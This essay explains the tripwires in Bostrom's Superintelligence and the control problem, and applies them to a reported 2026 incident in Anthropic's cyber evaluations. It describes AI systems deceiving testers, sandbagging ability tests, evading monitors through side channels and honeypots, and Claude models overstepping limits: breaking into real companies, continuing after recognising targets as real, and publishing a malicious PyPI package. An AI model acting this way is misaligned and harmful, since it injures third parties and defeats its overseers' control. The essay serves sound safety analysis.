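# Behavior, ability and content tripwires in Bostrom's Superintelligence

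## The control problem and Bostrom's definition of a tripwire

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a tripwire as a mechanism that tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system and shuts the system down when it detects signs of danger. Bostrom, a philosopher, was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. His book is about what could happen once machines become far more intelligent than people, and what people could do beforehand to make it go well. Bostrom discusses tripwires in little more than a page, in the chapter on keeping such a machine under control. He sorts them by whether they monitor the system's behavior, its abilities or the content of its internal processing.

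That page depends on a lot of earlier argument, much of it about why the obvious way to check a machine's safety would fail.

### Superintelligence and the control problem

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field people care about. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it can only play chess. The definition does not depend on how a system is built or whether it is conscious. One route to superintelligence he considers begins with a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. Each version designs a somewhat better successor, and under some conditions the system might quickly go from below human ability to far above it. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion.

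Bostrom's argument for expecting trouble starts from the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final values, meaning whatever a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would still have reasons to acquire hardware and energy and to remove anyone who might interfere, since those things help with nearly any goal. If it were also far enough ahead of everyone else to get its way, which Bostrom calls having a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could stop it. Human extinction could easily follow as a side effect of the machine's work on something else.

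Bostrom describes the task of preventing this in terms from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to look at houses. The agent wants the fee, and the buyer has no good way to tell how many houses the agent visited.

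A project to build a superintelligence has two principal-agent problems. First, the sponsor has to worry about whether the scientists will do what the sponsor wants. In an endnote, Bostrom imagines a technician, Dr. T. R. Eason, who sneaks in at night and changes the machine's goal from serving humanity to serving Dr. T. R. Eason. Background checks, version control and independent auditors can deal with this problem, though they cost money and slow the work. Second, the people behind the project have to worry about whether the machine will do what they want. Bostrom calls this the second principal-agent problem, or the control problem. He thinks it needs new techniques because the agent is the superintelligence itself.

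The project must also have a control method in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because a system with a decisive strategic advantage could block any later attempt. *Superintelligens, eksistentiel katastrofe og kontrolproblemet* (Elgaard, 2022), a Danish master's thesis from Aalborg University, goes through the chapter method by method. It concludes that the only real test of a solution is to apply it to an actual superintelligence, and that if the solution is wrong, it is too late to try another.

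### The treacherous turn

Bostrom thinks sandbox testing would fail for a superintelligence. In such a test, people would keep the machine in a closed environment where it could do little harm, and release it only after it had behaved well for long enough. Engineers check plenty of other technologies in roughly this way. Bostrom's objection is that good behavior in the sandbox is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. An unfriendly system clever enough to understand its situation would cooperate until people released it, and then for as long as they could still stop it. Once it was strong enough, it would strike without warning. He calls this the treacherous turn.

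Bostrom's account covers a system's abilities and internal workings as well as its outward behavior. If the programmers track its progress with intelligence tests, the system may underreport its gains and deliberately fail some of the harder ones. If they secretly inspect its source code and inner workings, a clever enough system might guess this and adjust its thinking. Some twenty pages later, Bostrom proposes tripwires that monitor behavior, ability and internal content, having already described a way around each kind.

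A system that deceives its makers need not be trying to survive. If it expects them to replace it with a new system that has similar goals, it might malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure draw the wrong lesson and trust the successor more. A system also doesn't have to be scheming from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to be useful and pleasant, so the AI is both. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better. A test in the early period would find no hidden intention because the AI did not yet have one.

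Bostrom expects ordinary experience to mislead people as well. If driverless vehicles and military robots had fewer accidents as their software got smarter, the public and the industry would conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. They would be right about systems of that kind, but the conclusion would stop holding once a system could plan around its overseers, and the accident statistics would not show when that happened.

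In an endnote to the chapter on control, Bostrom still allows testing a place among other safety measures. He points out that an AI's misbehavior during development clearly shows that something is wrong with it, while good behavior does not show that all is in order.

A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong made a similar point in terms of probability in *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content*. The commenter argued that passing safety tests cannot raise confidence that a system is safe above one minus the probability that it is unsafe and mimicking safety. This was a response to Danaher, who, on the commenter's reading, had treated each passed test as independent evidence.

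Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that a system is safe, a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe and fails the first test, and a 20 percent chance that it is unsafe but imitates a safe system perfectly. Passing one test rules out the 10 percent case and raises confidence in safety from 70 percent to 70/90, or about 78 percent. Passing more tests doesn't raise it further, because the safe system and the mimic pass them all. A single failure would show that the system is unsafe, because on these assumptions only an unsafe system fails.

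That argument depends on the word "perfectly." If the mimic slipped at random in one test out of a hundred, 300 passed tests would raise confidence to nearly 99 percent. So the pessimism about testing is warranted only if the system almost never slips or nobody can see its slips. Bostrom gives reasons to think a superintelligence could be like that, but he does not estimate how likely this is for the weaker systems that come before it, which are the ones a project would actually test.

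A tripwire shuts an AI down when a test gives a bad result, which is the only kind of result Bostrom thinks can be relied on. If a tripwire never fires, that is very little evidence that the AI is safe.

Some readers thought the worry was overblown. Katja Grace (2014) quotes two of them in *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for one week of an online reading group on the book. Brian Clegg, in a mostly favorable review, felt that Bostrom had not thought enough about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and called the matter an engineering problem. Both replies assume that somebody notices the trouble while the AI can still be stopped, and in the treacherous turn nobody does. A tripwire is still similar to Clegg's idea, but it uses an automatic detector instead of a person to trigger the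 shutdown.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom sorts the remaining options into two classes: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Under motivation selection he discusses writing goals or rules directly into the system, giving it modest ambitions, and specifying a procedure by which it can work out the right values. A project could also start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. If any of these methods succeeded, the system would be safe even without limits on what it can do. Capability control offers some protection in case the motives are wrong.

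Capability control has four forms. Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through restricted channels. This includes physical barriers, such as a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, and limits on the information that may leave the box. Incentive methods place the system in an environment where it has reasons to cooperate, for instance because its makers reward it or because other powerful agents would punish it for not cooperating. Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware.

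Tripwires are the fourth capability control method. At the start of his section on capability control, Bostrom describes them as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to containment failures or attempted transgressions. Elgaard explains that in a containment failure the system crosses a spatial boundary, while in a transgression it crosses a conceptual one, for example by lying or forming the intention to lie.

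### A sensor, a trigger condition and a shutdown

Bostrom writes that a tripwire "performs diagnostic tests on the system", possibly without the system's knowledge, and "effects a shutdown if it detects signs of dangerous activity". The full definition is on p. 137 of the 2014 hardback and p. 163 of the edition that Elgaard quotes, where the table of examples follows on p. 164.

A tripwire has three parts, though Bostrom does not separate them himself. A sensor collects information about the system. A trigger condition determines which readings count as signs of danger. A shutdown mechanism stops the system when a reading meets the condition. For an AI in a sealed room, the sensor might be a radio receiver, the condition any transmission from inside, and the shutdown mechanism a switch that cuts the power.

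Considering the parts of the mechanism separately is useful because each can fail while the others work. The receiver may not cover the frequency that the system uses. The trigger condition may be too narrow and miss a real danger, or too broad and cause a false alarm. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable because a tripwire, by definition, responds to signs of danger, which are only evidence of it. The shutdown may also come too late, or someone may undo it by switching the machine back on.

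The three kinds of tripwire differ in what sets them off:

- A behavior tripwire responds to what the system does, such as an attempt to get out of its confinement.
- An ability tripwire responds to how capable the system is or how fast it is improving.
- A content tripwire responds to what the system represents or processes internally, such as a change in its final values.

Bostrom's table sorts tripwires by "type of monitoring", but their trigger conditions and responses also vary, and by more than his definition allows. In the table, an ability tripwire slows or pauses the system so that the programmers can follow developments more closely, but does not shut it down. Growing competence is also not obviously a "dangerous activity", since a system could reach the threshold by doing exactly what its makers asked.

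So the definition, read strictly, fits behavior tripwires best, but on the next page Bostrom offers a trigger condition that covers all three kinds. He recommends that the designers write down how they expect the system to function and surround it with tripwires that fire when it violates any of those expectations. Unexpectedly rapid improvement violates an expectation even if the system has done nothing wrong, and so does a change in its final values that has not yet affected its behavior. This condition seems closer to what he had in mind. It also demands more of the designers, who have to know how the system normally operates before they can recognize a departure.

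A shutdown in Bostrom's sense is a temporary stop that gives the programmers time to find out what happened. They study the recordings, change the code or the surroundings, and restart the system. They might abandon the project, but only if the fault is fundamental. Later summaries often describe something more drastic than the book does. In Danaher's account for IEET, the whole project is "shut down and destroyed" when the system crosses a tripwire, and Elgaard also mentions destroying the AI as a possible result.

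The word's meaning has since changed in other ways. *Tripwire*, a LessWrong reference entry by plex and Dakara last updated in December 2024, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and shuts the AI down automatically. Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI's goals and its makers' intentions. An ability tripwire would hardly count under this definition, since a system can be dangerously capable and perfectly aligned. In AI policy, by contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" for the capability threshold in an if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. This use covers only the trigger condition, and a company's promise replaces the automatic shutdown.

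### Tripwires beside incentives, stunting and boxing

Bostrom distinguishes tripwires mainly by comparing them with incentive methods, which work through the system's expectations. His most detailed incentive scheme depends entirely on these expectations. It uses "cryptographic reward tokens", secret sequences of numbers that the makers have designed the AI to value as ends in themselves. Their total value is finite, and the first token gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it can ever get, the second gives it 99 percent of what is left, and so on. Bostrom then supposes the AI believes that it runs at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token if it defects and a risk below 1 percent if it cooperates.

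The numbers are just sufficient to make cooperation the better choice. Let R be the utility still to come, and assume that a failed defection costs the AI all of it. Defecting is then worth at most 0.98R, even if a successful defection yields all of R. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99R, or 0.9801R, from the next token alone. An AI that maximizes expected utility will therefore cooperate, though the margin can be as small as 0.0001R.

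The AI makes that comparison using its own beliefs about the risks. If it has never heard of the rule, or does not trust its makers to keep their side of it, the tokens will not restrain it. A tripwire does not depend on what the AI believes. Even if the AI puts the chance of detection at zero and goes ahead with its attempt, the tripwire will stop it, provided that the sensor and the shutdown work. This is why the definition can include the phrase about the system's lack of knowledge, which would make no sense for an incentive.

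A participant in Grace's reading group for *Superintelligence 13* brought up the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which illustrates the difference well. The machine responds automatically to a nuclear attack, but its Soviet owners have not yet told anyone that it exists. It is therefore worthless as a deterrent, even though it goes off as designed.

Bostrom considers tripwires closer to stunting. He notes that a project would use both as temporary protection during development, and he doubts that a tripwire could contain a fully developed superintelligence. The two can also have similar effects. Bostrom suggests stunting to regulate how fast an intermediate system gains capacity, and an ability tripwire that slows the system down does the same, but only when triggered.

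Stunting limits a system's usefulness all the time. Bostrom says that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent. A tripwire, by contrast, lets the system run at full ability until something meets the trigger condition. The project loses no useful work before then, but the system also has its full ability when it sets off the tripwire.

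Boxing prevents an AI from taking certain actions, while a tripwire detects an attempt and shuts the system down. For example, a metal mesh blocks a radio signal whether or not anyone notices the attempt to transmit. A receiver beside the mesh doesn't block the signal, but it reveals the attempt and can cut the power. The two methods work well together, and Bostrom's first examples of behavior tripwires are detectors around a boxed AI. Without a tripwire, a box might hold for years while the project learned nothing about the AI's attempts to get out, and a tripwire without a box helps only if the shutdown is faster than the harm.

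### The 2012 class of "checks and balances"

Bostrom had earlier put detection in a separate class from capability control. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom 2012), published in *Minds and Machines* two years before the book, analyzes ways of controlling an oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It divides control methods into capability control, motivational control and "checks and balances". The third class covers detection, including random checks of the oracle's answers. The paper also notes that the risk of detection affects the system's motivation. The book drops the third class and lists tripwires as the last of four capability control methods.

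The chapter does not argue for the change. It comes closest in an endnote about another method, social integration, in which an AI behaves well because other agents would otherwise punish it. Bostrom explains there why he counts this method as capability control even though it plainly works through incentives. He uses the term "motivation selection" only for methods that shape a system's final goals, and the threat of punishment does not change those goals. It prevents the system from reaching outcomes in which it gains from defecting and escapes the penalty.

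The same reasoning partly answers the 2012 observation. A shoplifter who leaves goods on the shelf because of the cameras still wants them. Likewise, a system that behaves well to avoid tripping an alarm has changed its plans but not its final values, so tripwires are not a form of motivation selection. A working tripwire also limits what the system can achieve, since it cannot transgress and keep running. If there are to be only two classes, Bostrom was right to put tripwires under capability control.

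It is unclear whether two classes are enough. In his IEET summary, Danaher found the heading "incentive methods" slightly confusing because these methods seemed to overlap with motivation selection. One question in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* was whether any solution falls outside the two classes. One commenter replied that an agent has a goal and works out which action will achieve it, so changing its action means changing either the goal or the way it works things out. The commenter then acknowledged a further option, changing the world so that different actions achieve the goal, and put incentive methods there.

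A tripwire fits this further option if the system knows about it, but a secret one fits badly. A secret tripwire changes what would happen if the system transgressed, but it doesn't influence what the system chooses to do, and it doesn't limit the system's abilities until it fires. When it fires, it stops the machine and shows the project what the system tried to do, such as reach the internet. The stop ends when someone restarts the machine, but the programmers keep the knowledge and may well use it to change the system's goals, which would be motivation selection. The old label "checks and balances" fitted this role better. The role is easy to overlook when tripwires are listed next to walls and slow processors.

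The choice of label affects one design decision, which is whether to let the system know about the tripwire. The system has to know for the tripwire to deter it, but detection works better if it doesn't, since a system that knows where the tripwire is can avoid it. The 2012 paper covered both effects. The book's definition leaves the question open with the word "possibly", though the contrast with incentive methods emphasizes detection. Detection is probably the right priority while developers are still trying to find out what they have built. If a system with dangerous goals behaves well only because it knows about the tripwire, its makers can't tell it from a safe one by watching how it behaves, which is the same problem they face when a system behaves well in a sandbox.

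## Behavior tripwires: watching what the system does

Bostrom's main example of a behavior tripwire is a set of detectors placed around a boxed AI to detect attempts to breach the containment, such as radio communication or the use of off-limits computing resources. In the sealed room with the radio receiver, a second detector could be a program that checks every request for files, memory or processors against a list of what the AI may use. If the AI tries to open a file that is not on the list, the program triggers the switch that cuts the power.

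Nobody needs to understand the AI for a behavior tripwire to work. A forbidden request looks the same whether it comes from a neural network or a hand-written program, and it can be detected without knowing the reason for it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, call tripwires "technical" if they depend only on how a program runs, and "semantic" if they refer to its thoughts or plans. They advised safety researchers to work on the technical ones first, because a semantic tripwire requires detailed knowledge of algorithms that mostly did not exist yet. Many companies use intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when code runs where it shouldn't, and the three researchers thought developers might adapt some of these into technical tripwires for AI.

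A behavior tripwire requires a lot of knowledge about the AI's surroundings. The designers have to know every channel through which the AI could do harm and put a sensor on each one. The dangerous act must also leave a detectable trace before it succeeds.

### Unknown channels and repeated attempts

It is hard to know every channel a system could use. For example, a computer without a transmitter can still emit radio waves, because moving electrons around in its processors produces them. Danaher, in his summary for IEET, asked how many of his readers had thought of that before he pointed it out.

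Other channels are harder to watch. Bostrom notes that outsiders can learn something from an AI's power consumption, its memory use or the traces it leaves after a shutdown, and that an AI expecting this could use them to influence observers. Babcock and colleagues suggest that it might adjust its computations so that the graph of its power use carries a message, which a radio receiver would not detect. The recordings that programmers study after a shutdown are also a channel, so Babcock and colleagues think a tripwire might need to censor the details of what set it off. This would protect the programmers from manipulation, but it would also withhold evidence they need to repair the system.

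Even a well-known channel can be insecure. Babcock and colleagues found that, within the previous two years, researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every major software product for running untrusted programs in isolation. Disconnecting the computers from the internet does not solve this, because an AI that can alter the machine it runs on may also be able to alter the detectors on that machine.

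They answer this by nesting several different barriers and placing the detectors in the outer layers. The AI has to break an inner barrier before it can reach the detector, which is designed to catch exactly that kind of break. Detection also makes failed attempts risky for the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get through a barrier has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. An AI that can keep trying has about a 95 percent chance of getting through within 300 attempts. If a detector catches nine out of ten failed attempts, and the first catch ends the run for good, the AI's chance of ever getting through falls to 0.01/(1 − 0.099), or about 1.1 percent.

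So even an imperfect detector can make a large difference against an AI that needs many attempts, though it makes no difference against one that succeeds the first time. The calculation also assumes that the AI cannot practice elsewhere and that the project does not restart it each time it is caught.

The shutdown also has to come before the harm, so the detectors are more useful when they register a blocked attempt or an early step in a multi-step plan.

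### Honeypots

A honeypot is a tempting but forbidden opportunity that the designers plant to see whether the system takes it. Bostrom's example is an "Ethernet port of Eden." The designers intend their AI to have no wish to use the internet, so they install what looks like an internet connection and wire it to a shutdown switch.

Bait reduces the problems of coverage and timing. The designers do not have to guess which route the AI would take if they can offer it one that looks easier than the others. The port leads nowhere, so nothing gets out when the AI uses it, and the shutdown does not have to be immediate. The signal is also fairly clear, since an AI that works as intended should have no reason to touch the port unless its task includes searching the network for open connections.

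*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a more formal version, for an agent that collects rewards and is penalized whenever sensors detect it in a forbidden zone. The agent might find an easy way to fool the sensors and enter the zones without penalty. To address this, the paper proposes an extra zone around a button that gives a reward. The penalty for entering this zone is larger than the reward but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. If the reward is 10 and the penalty is 12, an agent that cannot fool the sensors would lose 2 by pressing the button, so it stays away. An agent that can fool them would gain 10, and if its resources are limited, it will go to the button first. Pressing the button activates a safety interlock, which can shut the agent down.

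A clever agent might disable the interlock before pressing the button. The design prevents this by having the agent plan with a model of the world that omits the interlock, so that disabling it gains nothing. This is a neat solution when the designers can write the agent's world model themselves. It is much less clear how to get the same guarantee from a system that has learned its model from data, which may include descriptions of honeypots.

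Without such a guarantee, the trap works only as long as the AI believes the bait is real. "Thinking Inside the Box", a 2012 paper on oracle AI, makes this argument about "garden of Eden" traps, named after the garden with the forbidden tree. It concludes that they can help during early development but are nearly useless against a superintelligence. An early system may assume a port is there by accident, but a superintelligence would presumably wonder why people who had worked so hard to keep it offline had left a working connection within reach. The argument seems right about both kinds of system, but it leaves open how capable an AI can become before honeypots stop working. A project would need to know that to decide when to stop relying on them.

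### Random checks of an oracle's answers

With an oracle AI, the behavior to watch is whether its answers are true. Checking answers at random, as the 2012 paper proposes, saves work and prevents the oracle from knowing in advance which answers people will verify.

Suppose that people check 1,000 answers and find no errors. If a share p of all answers is false, the probability of getting 1,000 true ones in a row is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), which is about 0.003. An error rate above 0.3 percent would therefore produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, and statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. (A quick way to get the same figure is to divide 3 by the number of checks.)

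This information is useful for judging a machine that makes honest mistakes, but of very little use for judging one that has a reason to lie once. Suppose the oracle answers 100,000 questions and lies only once, giving the false answer that gets it released. Its error rate is 0.001 percent, or 1/300 of the bound. The 1,000 checks have a 1 percent chance of including the false answer, and people would have to check 95,000 answers to raise that chance to 95 percent.

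An error rate counts all answers equally, but some answers can do far more damage than others. People could make better use of their time by instead checking every answer on which something important depends, but they would have to know which answers those are and finish checking before they acted. They would also have to be able to check them. People cannot settle some of the questions they would most want to ask a superintelligence, so those questions would never be in the sample. An oracle that could tell which questions people can check could answer those truthfully and still mislead people on the rest.

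### Claude models on the open internet

A containment failure at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 showed how a real project can fail to watch a boundary. Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In capture-the-flag tests, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine and retrieve secret information, the "flag." According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines they worked from were connected to the internet. In seven runs, involving four models, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

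Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) details six of these runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and attacked that, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it recognized that the system was real and kept going. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

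Claude Mythos 5 took the longest series of steps. It found a fictional company's setup instructions for developers, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one and uploaded the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

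In the seventh run, which came to light later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic described the run in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

The faulty boundary was the most obvious one, between the test machines and the internet. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the machines were online. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

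Anthropic contrasts this with a case that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated test environment and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models did not have to break out because the way out was already open. The OpenAI case is closer to the breach Bostrom imagined. In Anthropic's case, the people in charge believed the test environment was isolated, so they saw little reason to monitor its boundary.

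No alarm alerted Anthropic to the intrusions. It began searching its records on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic found the January run with Opus 4.6 only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The first search had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

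Random checks would probably not have done better. The July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained an intrusion. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six.

Detecting the network connection would have been much easier. Everyone involved expected the machines to have no internet access, so a detector could have raised an alarm at the first successful connection to a public address, hours before much of the harm. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 had to get past its problems with phone numbers and email before it could publish anything. Bostrom recommends this sort of tripwire when he tells designers to write down how they expect the system to function. Anthropic had written the expectation into the prompt, but nothing was checking it on the network. An alarm at that point would have revealed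 the fault in the box, which was the first thing the staff needed to know, although it would not have proved anything about the model's intentions.

With such a detector, nobody would have needed to decide what the models believed, because the connection to the internet was there whatever they believed. In July Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. By September it had found signs of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of its transcript with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

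One group of monitors that Anthropic tried afterwards did depend on what the model wrote. These monitors read a model's reasoning after a run to check for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught the behavior in its tests. That is encouraging, though known incidents are easier to catch than future ones.

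The incidents also complicate the use of honeypots. A honeypot works only if the AI believes something fake is real, but these models treated even the real internet as fake, or at least said they did. If the open connection had been an Ethernet port of Eden, all seven runs would have triggered its shutdown switch. But when a model takes the bait because it thinks its surroundings are staged, that doesn't clearly show what it would do if it thought they were real. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a real simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

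A tripwire that detects internet connections doesn't help if the model has permission to make them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A tripwire would have had to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, which is a much harder condition to write than "no connections." Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, and a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Shutting the system down at every such sign would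 have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

An ordinary security alarm did go off in the Mythos 5 case. PyPI's systems automatically removed the malicious package about an hour after the model published it. PyPI responded faster than anyone else involved, but the fifteen systems had already installed the package. The alarm also detected only the package, not the agent that had made it. Anthropic learned of the upload from its own review and then informed PyPI.

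The security company's system was a scanner that routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. When it installed this package, the hidden code ran and sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up.

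## Ability tripwires: watching what the system can do

Bostrom proposes an ability tripwire that runs frequent automated tests of the AI's skill in various domains. The tripwire slows or pauses the AI if it improves unexpectedly fast or if its competence approaches what he calls the potential danger zone.

Danaher's summary for IEET lists the appearance of new abilities as a trigger, which Bostrom's table does not. This seems like a sensible addition, but tests can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to test for.

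The big advantage of measuring ability reliably is that a project can put off the harder question of its AI's motives, because an AI too weak to do serious harm is safe whatever its final values are. To do this, the project has to know which abilities are dangerous and at what level. It also needs tests that measure those abilities, and an AI that shows in the tests what it can do.

### Level and rate triggers

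A level trigger compares a test result with a fixed threshold. For example, a project that doesn't want its AI to be able to break into well-defended networks could give it hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and pause it once it solved those at a chosen level. It wouldn't matter how long the AI had taken to reach that level.

A rate trigger compares the change between tests with a forecast. If the designers expect the AI's score to double every four months and it doubles in two weeks, the trigger fires, even if the AI is still a poor hacker. The designers don't have to know at what score the AI becomes dangerous, but they need a forecast to judge whether it is improving unexpectedly fast.

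A project needs one trigger for the AI's level of ability and another for its rate of improvement. An AI that improves exactly as forecast will reach a dangerous level without setting off the rate trigger. If an AI suddenly starts improving very fast, it could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests of its level, and the speed of its early gains may be the only warning.

The rate trigger is slow to give a clear answer because test scores are noisy. Suppose a project tests its AI every month. If ability doubles every four months, the score should rise by 19 percent between tests, and if it doubles every two months, by 41 percent. When each score can be off by 10 percent, the project cannot tell the two apart from one month's rise. After four months the difference is obvious, but by then the faster AI's ability has already quadrupled, while the slower one's has doubled.

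### How much warning a level trigger gives

A simple model shows when a level trigger leaves enough time. Let D be the level at which the AI becomes dangerous, T the lower level at which the tripwire fires, and d the time the AI's ability takes to double. The AI's ability must double log2(D/T) times to get from T to D, so the warning time is d × log2(D/T).

The AI might cross T just after a test, in which case a whole test interval passes before anyone can notice. The project then needs time to read the result and pause the AI. The tripwire is certain to work only if the warning time is longer than the test interval plus the response delay.

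If T is a quarter of D, the AI is two doublings away from danger when it crosses the threshold. The table shows how much warning this gives at three speeds. The last column shows how high the project could set the threshold if it tested weekly and took three days to respond.

| Doubling time | Warning time if T is a quarter of D | Highest threshold that leaves ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 94 percent of D |
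| 1 week | 2 weeks | 37 percent of D |
| 1 day | 2 days | 0.1 percent of D |

With daily doubling, the AI spends only two days between the threshold and the danger level. A weekly test has a 2 in 7 chance of falling in that window, and even then the three-day response comes too late. Lowering the threshold to a thousandth of D would solve this in theory, but the project would have to pause an AI that was nowhere near dangerous, and would probably be doing so all the time.

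Bostrom takes such speeds seriously. He defines a fast takeoff as a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. In his account, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of that effort, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one, and doublings may get shorter. If the first doubling after the threshold takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the AI reaches D after six months instead of eight. All further doublings, however many, fit within another two months.

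One solution is to test the AI after each improvement it makes to itself, instead of on a schedule, and let it install the next improvement only if it passes. An AI that improved faster would then be tested more often, and the tripwire could miss the danger only if a single improvement multiplied the AI's ability by more than D/T. This works as long as the project controls how the AI improves itself, which is also when a fast takeoff would be easiest to prevent.

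Measured progress has so far been closer to the slow end of the table. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, but its updated figures show it growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. A threshold set at a quarter of the danger level would have given 14 months of warning at the old rate and would give about seven at the new one.

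Today's models also don't improve the way Bostrom's seed AI does. A model's abilities stay mostly the same after training, and the big gains come with the next model. This makes testing easier, because a company can test each model before anyone uses it. But it also means that progress comes in jumps, which could be large.

The model makes tripwires look easier to set than they are, because it treats ability as a quantity with a known danger level, D, and nobody has such a number for most abilities. D also can't be higher than the level at which the AI could prevent people from pausing it, since a tripwire that fires after that does nothing. For example, if an AI could take over the computers that run its own tests with less hacking ability than it would need to damage a power grid, the danger zone starts at that lower level.

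### Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities

AI companies began adopting thresholds for dangerous abilities in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's use of "tripwire" for such a threshold comes from Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at Carnegie, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. In one of his examples of an if-then commitment, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

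The company delays the model only if such safeguards are not ready. In Bostrom's version, the pause comes first and gives people time to investigate. Karnofsky wants people to do most of the thinking beforehand, and a company that prepared well enough might never have to pause.

The different responses make sense because the dangers are different. Five of Karnofsky's six tripwires mainly concern what people could do with a model. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, two about cyberattacks and one about persuasion. A model that could help build a biological weapon harms nobody while it sits on a secure server, so controlling access is a reasonable response. The sixth tripwire is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. That danger starts inside the company, where filters on users' requests don't help, and it is much closer to the one Bostrom had in mind.

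Karnofsky chose abilities that could plausibly lead to catastrophes costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and that might appear relatively soon. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom lists six strategically important "superpowers." Hacking, social manipulation, technology research and amplifying one's own intelligence all have rough counterparts on Karnofsky's list. Strategizing does not, although Karnofsky mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as candidates for later. So people have a decent idea of which weapons and hacking abilities to test for, but a much weaker idea of which abilities an AI would need for a treacherous turn.

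The danger an AI poses can also change while the AI stays the same. Karnofsky points out that the biological risk from a model depends on how well society controls access to materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis. If those controls weaken, an old test result may no longer be reassuring.

Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that someone could run within a year or so. For example, a model could guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. If the model did well, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability, and he thinks the company should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

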